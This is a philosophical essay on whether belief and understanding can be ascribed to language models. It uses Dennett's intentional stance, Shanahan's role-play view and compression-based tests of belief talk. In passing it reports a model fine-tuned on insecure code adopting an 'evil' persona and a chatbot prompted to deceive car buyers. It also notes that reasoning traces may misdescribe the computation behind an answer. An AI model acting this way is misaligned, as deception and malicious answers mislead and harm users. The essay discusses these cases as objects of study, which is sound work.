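# The intentional stance and claims of understanding in neural language models

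## Three ways of describing a machine, and the question they raise

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), introduced the idea with a chess-playing computer as the main example, and philosophers still disagree about how much a person who predicts in this way has to accept about the thing predicted. The disagreement matters outside philosophy now that researchers and users talk about neural language models in the same vocabulary. Here are three sentences of the kind they produce:

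- The classifier thinks the review is positive.
- The model assumes the doctor is a man.
- The model understands negation.

Each of these is an attribution, meaning a sentence that ascribes a mental state to a system, but some are stronger claims than others. "Thinks the review is positive" may be just an informal way of reporting an output. "Assumes" implies that an unstated premise shapes the output, as when a model continues a story about a doctor with the word "he". "Understands negation" credits the model with a general ability, which should show in how it handles "not good", "hardly a triumph" and sentences that nobody has written yet.

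### The machines

All three sentences are about neural networks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a network as layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Nobody writes down the rule that turns input into output. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over millions or billions of examples.

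A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. To produce text, the system picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer string. Most current models are transformers, networks that first represent each token as a list of numbers and then revise that list at every layer using the other tokens. As a result, the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can carry information about the class. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies.

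Developers train a narrow classifier only to assign inputs to a few fixed labels, for example by showing it thousands of film reviews that people have marked positive or negative. Suppose that for a new review the last layer yields a score of 2.1 for "positive" and −0.4 for "negative". A standard formula turns the difference of 2.5 into a probability of about 0.92, and the program prints "positive". Whatever input it receives, it can respond only with one of these two labels.

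A network's activation state is the set of numbers it computes at one layer or time step for a given input. It changes with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The activation state is therefore the natural place to look for anything in the classifier that corresponds to its "thinking" that this particular review is positive, as opposed to its general disposition to sort reviews.

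Machine-learning papers usually call such a state a representation, which can easily mislead readers new to the field. As Millière and Buckner point out, practitioners often use the word for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. Philosophers require more, including that the system use the information and that the state be capable of error. Dennett wrote that a theorist who calls some internal event a signal or a message "takes out a loan of intelligence", because a message has no effect without something that can read it. The theorist repays the loan by explaining the reader in terms that don't presuppose intelligence. Someone who writes of "the model's representation of the doctor's gender" takes out the same kind of loan. Dennett recommends such borrowing as a research tactic, but calling a state a representation doesn't explain anything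 by itself.

### Physics, design and reasons

Dennett's three stances are three bases for prediction, and one can take any of them towards the same object.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does this informally when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The method would work in principle for a computer, but there are too many variables for it to be practical except when something is wrong. For example, we can predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

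In the design stance, one predicts what a thing will do by assuming that it has a certain design and that its parts will do their jobs, whatever they are made of. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Design descriptions can be coarse or fine, so an engineer may treat a computer as a set of strategy generators, of multipliers, or of transistors. Predictions at any of these levels fail when the thing malfunctions or ends up in conditions its design did not allow for. Predicting what an alarm clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium, for example, requires a return to physics.

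The intentional stance further assumes that the system is well designed. The predictor asks what the system should most reasonably do, given its goals and information, rather than how its parts work. This saves a great deal of work but is riskier, because a malfunction or any weakness in the design will spoil the prediction.

For the review classifier, a physical prediction would follow currents through a chip. A design prediction might be that it will print "positive" because its developers trained it to separate praise from complaint and this review is full of praise. An intentional prediction would be that it will print "positive" because it wants to label reviews correctly and believes that this one praises the film. The last two predictions are the same, so describing the classifier as wanting and believing adds nothing to the prediction.

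The design stance is harder to use with a large language model because no engineer designed the finished mechanism. The developers chose an architecture and a training objective, and training produced the mechanism. "It is built to predict the next token" is true of the first stage of that training, but it is little help in predicting how the model will answer a particular question. Some people infer from it that the model does nothing else and so cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores the later stages of training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does. Rejecting it removes a quick argument against the claim that "the model understands negation", but gives no reason to accept that claim.

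### The strategy at the chessboard

In Dennett's intentional strategy, we treat the object as a rational agent. We work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those desires based on those beliefs.

The prediction depends mostly on what the system ought to believe and do. By default, the predictor assumes that the system believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a misperception or a lie from somebody the system had reason to trust. The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as the system makes mistakes.

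Suppose a person playing against a chess program leaves a knight where the program's bishop can take it. The knight is bait. If the bishop takes it, the program will lose a rook after a few forced moves. The player assumes that the program is rational. Since it has access to the position and the rules and can search several moves ahead, it ought to believe that it can take the knight but would lose a rook by doing so. It ought to want checkmate and, as a means to that, to keep its stronger pieces. Because a rook is worth more than a knight, the player predicts that the bishop will stay where it is, without having seen any of the program's code.

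The general question, as Dennett put it in 1971, is what it would be most rational for the computer to do given goals x, y, z, constraints a, b, c and information p, q, r about the present state of affairs. An error about any of these can make the answer wrong. It might matter, for instance, whether the program has information that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead. The strategy often doesn't identify a single best move, but it is still useful because it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to the perhaps half a dozen that have some merit. If the program blunders in regular ways, the predictor can list those blunders as exceptions. With enough exceptions, the predictor is no longer assuming rationality and has returned to the design stance.

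John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that Dennett had been too generous to the chess programs of the time. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) observed that their beliefs almost always concerned particular positions. None could represent a general judgement, such as that Black has a weak pawn and that pressure on it may cramp Black's game, and McCarthy blamed many of their failures on this. McCarthy also distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. Many programs could draw a conclusion by a valid rule without being able to represent anything about the rule. Similarly, a language model might handle "not" correctly in one sentence after another without having any belief about negation, so anyone who says that a model "understands negation" should specify whether they mean the ability or the belief.

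### The thermostat

McCarthy was more permissive than Dennett about simple machines. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". He treated usefulness as a separate matter, which depends on whether the ascription helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Even someone who has the complete program listing may find it useful, because the program's current state may be impossible to observe directly and a full simulation may be far too slow. It can also be easier to find a fault by asking what the program wrongly "believes" than by reading the code.

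McCarthy's test case was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy writes B(s, p) for "in state s, the machine believes the sentence p". For the thermostat, p can only be "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" or "The room is OK", one for each temperature range. Its only goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

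Ascribing beliefs to machines is less arbitrary than it looks, because McCarthy gives criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs at once. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include the obvious consequences of one another. They should change sensibly with new information and make the machine's behaviour look rational given its goals. If two assignments explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone is assigned none. The thermostat's three beliefs meet these criteria, even though it does not reason.

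McCarthy concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. He claims only that, across all the thermostats one might build, the pattern of beliefs varies less than the mechanisms that measure the temperature. A short note from the same year, *Small Intentional Systems* (JMC, 1979), signed with McCarthy's initials, gives two further reasons for considering such simple cases. One is that when a system is simple enough to understand completely, we can see how talk of its beliefs relates to the underlying process. The other is that including small cases keeps the theory regular, just as including zero and one keeps the number system regular, although nobody would have invented numbers just to count to one. The note also compares a heating engineer, who can take the design stance, with a householder who may know too little to do so. McCarthy thought a theory would be awkward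 if it allowed the householder to speak of the thermostat's beliefs only until they had studied its wiring.

Even so, McCarthy holds that one can ascribe the belief "The room is too cold" to the thermostat without claiming that it understands what being too cold is. The structure of the quoted sentence belongs to the language of the people describing the device.

Dennett also counts the thermostat as an intentional system, though about the most rudimentary one worth considering, but he excludes the lectern. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move, but everybody already knew that, so the beliefs add no predictive power. Dennett doubts that the thermostat's state is about heat in any rich sense, because the same control mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water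 in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, one can say only that it "believes" some A is too F or too G. If it also had several ways of finding out the temperature, some knowledge of geography, and the job of choosing and buying the fuel, fewer and fewer other uses would fit it, and its states would become more definitely about warmth and this room. Dennett sees "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a human being, only differences of degree, though very great ones.

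The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that this is too permissive. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs is legitimate only where it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. For example, a sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement fully account for this behavior, so attributing a belief about food adds nothing. But when an animal gets food in many ways, prompted by many kinds of sensory input, only the idea of getting food unites those occasions.

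McCarthy's defence of the thermostat appeals to a sort of unity across different devices, whereas Bennett asks for unity within the behaviour of one. Bennett's demand seems more useful to someone judging a sentence about a particular model, because it gives them something to look for. Suppose the reviews that a classifier labels positive have little in common except that they praise the film, some ironically and some by understatement. Then "it thinks the review is positive" may add something to the explanation. But a word list is enough to explain the labels if the reviews share "superb" and a few similar words. A system with only two possible outputs can also never show the variety of action that Bennett finds in the animal.

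### What the stance leaves open

In 1971 Dennett thought it a mistake to worry about whether the chess computer really has beliefs. He defined an intentional system only as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it, and the predictions are the same whether we call these states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later he held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The strategy had hardly changed, but he now drew a much stronger conclusion from its success.

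A reader can accept the procedure and still hesitate over the conclusion, and hesitate more over the word "understands", which McCarthy withheld from a device he credited with three beliefs. The intentional stance justifies a way of predicting a system's behavior. What else, if anything, justifies the claim that the system understands?

To answer that question for a particular sentence, we first have to settle what the sentence claims and about which system. We then have to find out whether it predicts behaviour better than a plain design description does. Next, we look for an internal state that carries the relevant information and affects the output. If there is one, we still have to work out what the state is about, what would make it wrong, whether having it amounts to believing or assuming anything, and what understanding requires beyond that.

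## Settling what is claimed, and of which system

Suppose someone gives a language model the opening "The doctor put down the chart and sighed, because" and the model continues with "he". A person watching remarks that the model assumes the doctor is a man. Before anyone can check the remark, they need to know what it claims. It has at least four readings, which become plain once we rewrite the sentence:

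- Mechanism: "After this text, the model's weights make 'he' more probable than 'she'."
- Behaviour: "Whatever we ask about this story, the model will respond like someone who takes the doctor to be a man."
- Representation: "One of the model's activation states carries the information that the doctor is male, the model uses it to choose words, and it would be wrong if the doctor were a woman."
- Mental state: "The model assumes that the doctor is a man, in the sense in which a human reader of the story might assume it."

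On the mechanism reading, "assumes" is shorthand for a process whose details the speaker doesn't know or doesn't need. The model's probabilities determine whether the sentence is true. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.2, the sentence is true, but that doesn't imply anything about what the model will do with the rest of the story.

Someone who intends the behavioural reading is predicting much more. If we ask the model to name the doctor, it should mostly offer men's names. If the next line is "She picked the chart up again", it should treat "she" as someone else, perhaps a nurse. If we then tell it that the doctor is a woman, its answers should change to match. A model could fail all of these tests and still prefer "he" after "because".

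The representation reading concerns the inside of the network, and people easily confuse it with talk of beliefs. Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, separate the two using the example of a smart speaker. John asks it for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". John might conclude that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song, or that one component transcribed his request incorrectly and another searched for the resulting text. Both explanations mention states that are about something, but only the first ascribes a belief. A researcher who finds a state that carries the doctor's gender has, so far, an explanation of the second kind.

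It may also be unclear whose view of the doctor such a state reflects. Andreas, in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), argues that a model trained on human writing can come to represent the beliefs and desires of whoever produced the text. The state might then carry the information that the narrator takes the doctor to be a man, even if the doctor is a woman or the model itself assumes nothing about the doctor's gender.

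Philosophers disagree about what the mental-state reading adds. Interpretationists think the reading is true if the behavioural predictions succeed well enough, while representationalists about belief also require a suitable internal state. Anyone who intends this reading therefore has to explain what they mean by "assume" and provide evidence.

### McDermott's meaningless label

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that AI researchers were fooling themselves with "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving programs or data structures labels such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott said the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see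 whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later quoted it.

McDermott's programmers wrote their loops and named them in advance, whereas researchers give suggestive names to what they have already found inside a neural network. Suppose researchers find an activation state that differs between stories about male and female doctors, and name it the "gender-assumption feature". Under McDermott's rule, they would have to call it G0034 and report only that its value differs between the two sets of stories. If they have also altered G0034 and seen the pronouns change, they can report that too. Otherwise, the idea that the model assumes anything comes only from the name.

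The same habit affects names for outputs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of language that describes AI in human terms, discusses the terms "chain of thought" and "reasoning traces" for the text that a model generates before its final answer. This text is a sequence of tokens that may or may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer, and some researchers prefer to call it "intermediate computations". The review also recommends replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that the system's output contains the answer.

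That replacement is safe, but it often changes the claim. People who say that a model knows the capital of France usually expect it to produce "Paris" even when the question is reworded, put in another language or buried in a quiz. The cautious sentence reports one output and omits this prediction. A better rewrite would state the prediction so that it can be tested. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand when their scope is explicit. McDermott's test also leaves open the possibility that G0034 implements some understanding, and only rules out counting the label as evidence.

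### Bob, BOT and Burundi

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, is the best-known application of this kind of caution to language models. It begins with remarks that nobody minds, such as "My phone thinks we're in the car park". These are uses of the intentional stance, and they are harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask a watch to be more accurate. Such remarks are easier to take seriously when they are about language models. People found, for instance, that a model does better on reasoning problems when told to "think step by step".

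Shanahan then asks us to compare two short conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Since Bob is often wrong about such things, she also asks BOT, a fictional question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might reasonably say that Bob and BOT both knew. Is she using "knew" in the same sense for both?

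Bob understands that a person is asking, and he answers to tell her something. He can also find out whether a statement is true in many ways, such as looking, consulting a book, asking someone better informed, or arguing the point with a friend. BOT has a language model and software that manages the turns of the conversation. Before Alice's question reaches the model, the software adds a hidden passage that introduces a dialogue between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, with a few sample questions and answers. The model then computes how such a text would probably continue.

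Shanahan considers it a category mistake to ascribe the belief about Burundi to the bare model. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing a fact about the world. We can still say that the model "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. He thinks the whole dialogue system is the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but that one as simple as BOT doesn't have them, because it can't check its words against the world or revise them in light of what it finds.

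So Shanahan accepts Alice's remark as casual speech, but he doesn't think the intentional stance justifies saying everything of BOT that one might say of Bob. He thinks it wrong, even as a manner of speaking, to say that BOT knows a person is asking or has any idea what Alice wants to find out.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate without caveats. He rejected some readers' interpretation that he was arguing that a language model can't believe anything because it merely predicts words. He described a series of systems for which the word becomes more appropriate: the bare model, the simple chatbot, a model that also takes images, one that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally one that controls a robot. The word ordinarily applies where somebody checks whether a pot is full of water and then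 acts on what they find, and a simple chatbot can't make that check.

By this standard, the warning about BOT applies less strongly to the assistants people use in 2026, many of which search the web and examine users' photographs. If a user asks such an assistant to write to a Dr Okafor, it could look up the clinic's staff page before choosing between "he" and "she". If it could have checked but wrote "he" without doing so, the word "assumes" describes it more naturally than it describes BOT.

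Shanahan's 2022 argument is harder to defend where it holds that the bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, can't be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model has no access to anything outside its text. A network might learn from text alone to distinguish statements that people treat as true from those they treat as false. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) cites work that identified a single direction in a model's activation states encoding whether the model represents a claim as true or false. This doesn't show that the model has beliefs, but we have to look inside a network to find out whether it has such a state. The same work found that which claims the model represents as true depends on the character it is playing.

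### Roles, and who plays them

Talk of characters comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which proposes that a dialogue system plays a character, and that we may ascribe beliefs to the character without ascribing them to the machine. The hidden prompt sketches a helpful assistant, the model continues the script as such an assistant would, and the conversation gradually extends or overwrites the sketch. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. On this account, the system is playing a truthful person from the standpoint of 2018, who would believe the statement, but the system itself doesn't literally believe it.

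"Role Play with Large Language Models" refines its comparison of a chatbot to an actor, because a human actor normally knows the part in advance. It describes the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters in play at once and narrows them down as the text grows. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one, since it can make each answer fit the earlier ones. When the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the player regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, which wouldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

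Regeneration is also an easy way to check the doctor sentence. If the probabilities really are 0.7 and 0.2, about one continuation in five will begin with "she", which would be odd if the system assumed the doctor was a man. The system has only a tendency, even though the narrator of each finished story may have a definite view.

Shanahan and colleagues use the same method to sort false statements. A system that is making things up will give widely varying answers to the same prompt, while one playing an honest but misinformed character will give nearly the same answer every time. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but its story should change with what the listener already knows. Suppose a system prompted to cheat car buyers meets one buyer who knows the car's mileage and another who knows its age. It should lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, and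 someone who plays both buyers in turn can detect the deception.

The role-play view was proposed for base models, which have had no training beyond next-token prediction. Its proponents thought it unclear how far further training would undermine the distinction between the simulator and its characters, and they noted that a chatbot could easily commit to an object in twenty questions by recording it in a hidden monologue. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) proposes a related view, on which a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a make-believe.

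An obvious reply is that a role needs a player. We can predict an improvising actor's angry character because the actor does intend to portray anger. If nothing in a language model has beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation of why its characters are so predictable. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) considers the explanation that the model combines patterns from human writing. He compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense although no single person is its author. Shevlin finds the comparison apt for base models, which drift between voices, but much less convincing for today's assistants, which keep to a fairly stable character while they take in new information, use tools and cooperate with other agents.

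Shevlin is right that something has to account for this stability, but I see no need for it to have beliefs. A mechanism that tracks what a helpful person would write next might be enough, and it could include quite elaborate representations. Shanahan and colleagues likewise deny that the simulator has beliefs or goals of its own. There is some evidence that something steadier underlies the roles a model plays. Beckmann and Butlin report a study in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact, as one would expect if the model were, in some sense, only pretending to be Charles Darwin. We would still have to ask whether the steadier part believes anything, which is the same question about mental states.

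### Three frameworks

Shevlin sorts positions by whether current AI systems have any mental states and whether it is appropriate for users to ascribe such states to them. On the "mindless machines" view, the answer to both questions is no. On the "mere roleplay" view, the systems have no mental states, but ascribing them is appropriate as a useful heuristic, much as it is when we discuss characters in a novel. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, which Shevlin finds increasingly attractive, models may warrant limited ascriptions of belief, desire and intention, and perhaps little else. He sets aside whether models are conscious and whether their states have content in a demanding sense, so his case depends on the answers to those questions.

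A common argument against machine minds is that a language model is just matrix multiplication or next-token prediction, so beliefs have nothing left to explain. This resembles the redescription fallacy. Shevlin replies with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. One can describe the human sense of temperature by its purpose (detecting when it is too hot or too cold), by the procedure it uses (comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors) and by the nerves that carry out the procedure. None of these descriptions makes the others redundant. By the same reasoning, an account of a model's arithmetic doesn't rule out a psychological description of it.

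Lower-level facts matter for some mental concepts, which Shevlin calls "deep". A concept is deep if it applies only to states produced in a particular way, and "shallow" if it applies largely regardless of how they are produced. Mental imagery is a deep concept. People with aphantasia report having little or no imagery, yet many of them do well at tasks such as rotating an object in the mind. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind of it. Nausea is also deep, since it depends on particular bodily processes. Shevlin counts belief and desire as relatively shallow, because we usually ascribe them from stable patterns of behaviour. A friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming believes that eating meat is wrong, whatever is happening in the friend's brain at the moment.

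This explains why one might accept "the model believes that Paris is in France" but reject "the model feels sick", even if the same system produced both sentences about itself. Models learn from human writing, which is full of reports of inner states, so we would expect them to produce such reports whether or not the reports were true. Some are plainly false. When Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude run a vending business, the system wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which is well described as role-play.

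Not everyone agrees that belief is shallow. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs require internal representations with a particular structure, and some psychologists also require human traits, such as discomfort at contrary evidence. Models probably fail the more human of these requirements. Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including responsiveness to evidence and how freely a state combines with others in inference. A chess program's "beliefs" would score low because they concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost any subject that people write about. This approach lets someone say how a model's state resembles a belief and how it doesn't, but it makes a bare "the model believes that p" less informative, since the speaker has to say which dimensions they mean.

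### The network, the conversation or the persona

"The model" is ambiguous too. Suppose one user tells an assistant that Dr Okafor is a woman, and another user tells it in a separate conversation that Dr Okafor is a man. The same trained network handles both conversations, and neither changes its weights. If the network is what has the belief, then it seems to believe both statements at once.

The philosopher David Chalmers takes up this problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" so that one can ask what has them before deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers wants a bearer that actually processes the inputs and outputs, lasts through a conversation, has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really has the ones we ascribe to it, and forms a single unified system.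 The trained network fits these criteria poorly because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts.

The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and each machine serves many other users at the same time. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the network as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and can be added to and emptied even though machines around the world maintain it. Chalmers prefers a slightly broader candidate, the thread, which continues even if the company switches to a different model partway through the conversation.

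Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models partway through a conversation replaces one bearer with another. As a transformer processes a conversation, it stores numbers for every token at every layer, and later tokens draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. Some of the links carry plans. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, and steered the line towards that word. A different model taking over halfway through would receive the words so far but not those states. It would compute its own, and might end the line with "habit". The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and rejects every lasting bearer, because he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the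 next. The stored states count against his description, although one could still doubt that they connect the steps as memory connects the stages of a person's life.

A third candidate is the persona, a stable character that a model can return to in different conversations. Some of the evidence came by accident, when researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. The training seems to have shifted the model towards a general "evil" character that was already available in its weights. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a model after a long conversation had led it to describe itself as conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then altered the stored states from its own earlier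 replies, without changing the transcript, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

On one view they take seriously, the bearer changes when the persona changes within a conversation. On another, all conversations in which the same persona is active share one bearer, which brings back the problem of Dr Okafor. They don't choose between these two views and the virtual instance. The evidence for distinct personas is still limited, since the only study to map the range of characters covered 275 roles in three open models.

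We can often avoid the general problem when judging a particular sentence by ascribing the belief or ability to the system the evidence is about. If a model prefers "he" for doctors across thousands of unrelated prompts, the preference belongs to the trained network. If it writes "he" because the user mentioned the doctor's beard six messages ago, the assumption, if it is one, belongs to the conversation. If the preference appears only while the model is writing as a 1950s novelist, it belongs to the character. "The model understands negation" is normally about the network, because an ability should carry over from one conversation to the next. A narrow classifier has no conversations or personas, so a claim about it can only be about the trained network or a single run of it. "The classifier thinks this review is positive" is about a run, and "the classifier thinks 'superb' is a good sign"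 is about the network.

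## Testing whether talk of beliefs predicts what a model does

Someone who says that a model assumes the doctor is a man, and means this as a claim about behaviour, is predicting what the model will do. A few correct predictions aren't enough to support the claim, since we can also predict correctly that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. We need to know how much a description in terms of beliefs adds to a plainer one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) suggested a way to measure this using the mathematics of data compression.

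### Bars in the noise

Dennett's example is a set of six small pictures, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In a clean print, each row would alternate ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, to make five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". His program printed some dots in the wrong colour, and the number varies between pictures. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) redraws them with noise levels from 1% in D to 50% in F. The bars are still visible in A and C, which have 25% noise, but nobody can see any in F.

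Dennett decides whether the pattern is really there in A by asking how many bits it takes to send the picture to somebody else. The sender can always transmit the "bit map", which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. If the dots are random, no message can be shorter. If they aren't, the sender can save bits by stating a rule and listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

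The arithmetic shows how much noise a pattern can tolerate. Picture D has about nine wrong dots. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots, so listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits, and stating the rule takes only a few more. With 25% noise, there are about 225 wrong dots, and listing them one by one would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 in the bit map. But a more efficient code can use the fact that the rule gets three dots in four right. It needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits, so bar code still saves 170 bits, minus the few needed to state the rule. At 50% noise, the exceptions take the full 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing.

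A noisy pattern can be worth using, as Dennett illustrates with two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones bets on plain bar code and expects many mistakes. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and expects only 5% of his bets to fail. Brown is right more often but has to work harder for each prediction, and Jones may get just as rich by placing more bets. Dennett says that both patterns are real because both gamblers do better than chance, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on the elaborate patterns astrologers see in events.

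Predicting a system's behavior from its apparent beliefs and goals can take far less work than calculating it from the rules that govern its parts. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to one fixed rule, and in principle someone could build a chess-playing computer out of them. An observer who applied the rule could predict every cell with certainty, but would have to work through trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who saw that the computer was playing chess could work out its likely next move in their head, but would sometimes be wrong.

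### What a belief description has to beat

Almost any description of a language model's output takes fewer bits than a bit map, because English is far from random. A more interesting comparison for talk of beliefs is the best plain design description that anyone can offer, which will also save many bits.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, restates Dennett's idea in a form that lets us compare rival models. The best model M of the data D is the one with the smallest total description length, L(M) + L(D | M), which is the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Gładziejewski's example is the string 0110111001101110, with each error counted as one bit and the instruction to repeat counted as zero. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits to state and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111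 twice" takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits, so the second model is the best of the three.

But it wins only because Gładziejewski's candidates leave out a better description. "Repeat 01101110 twice" also takes 8 bits and makes no errors. A belief description can likewise win because nobody thought of a better design description, and someone who favours talk of beliefs has little reason to look for one.

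To make the comparison for the doctor sentence, we could give a model many short stories about doctors, ask it questions about them, and keep 100 of its responses out of sight while we write two descriptions. The baseline description is that the model favours masculine words after "doctor", in proportions we have counted. The belief description is that the model takes the doctor in each story to be a man unless the story says otherwise, and answers accordingly. We would use each description to assign a probability to every possible response, then compare the probabilities assigned to the responses the model actually gave.

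Suppose the geometric mean of those probabilities is 0.6 for the baseline and 0.8 for the belief description. The geometric mean is the right average because the probability of a whole series is the product of the individual probabilities. Recording an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the 100 responses take about 73.7 bits under the baseline and 32.2 under the belief description. The gain is 100 × log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 41.5 bits.

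We have to subtract any extra bits needed to state the beliefs from this gain. If we choose each belief from a list of 32 candidates, it takes 5 bits, so eight beliefs take 40 bits and leave a gain of 1.5. A ninth would turn that into a loss unless it improved the predictions. Over 1,000 responses with the same averages, the gain before subtracting would be 415 bits, and the eight beliefs would still take 40. The test therefore favours a few beliefs that apply widely over many that each explain only one unexpected answer.

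Someone who only wants good predictions could stop at the 41.5 bits, since the hidden responses already guard against beliefs invented after the fact. Dennett's criterion also counts the length of the description, because it is meant to distinguish finding a pattern from restating the data in another vocabulary.

In *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, the blogger jacktlab retells a thought experiment of Dennett's about two black boxes joined by a wire. Pressing one button on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and the other button always produces green. The first box sends a different string of 10,000 bits each time. Scientists can trace every circuit and still find no rule for which strings produce which colour. The pattern holds because each box contains a database of facts about the world. The button for red sends a sentence that is true according to the first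 box's database, the button for green sends one that is false, and the second box checks the sentence against its own database.

The rule "red for truths, green for falsehoods" predicts the lights without ascribing a belief to anything, though no description of the circuits would give us that rule in a usable form. Ascribing beliefs to the second box improves the predictions only if its database contains mistakes, because then the light follows the database rather than the facts. Similarly, saying that a language model believes Paris is in France predicts nothing more than saying that it answers easy geography questions correctly. The useful test questions are those the model gets wrong, or those somebody has misinformed it about.

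### Agents and devices

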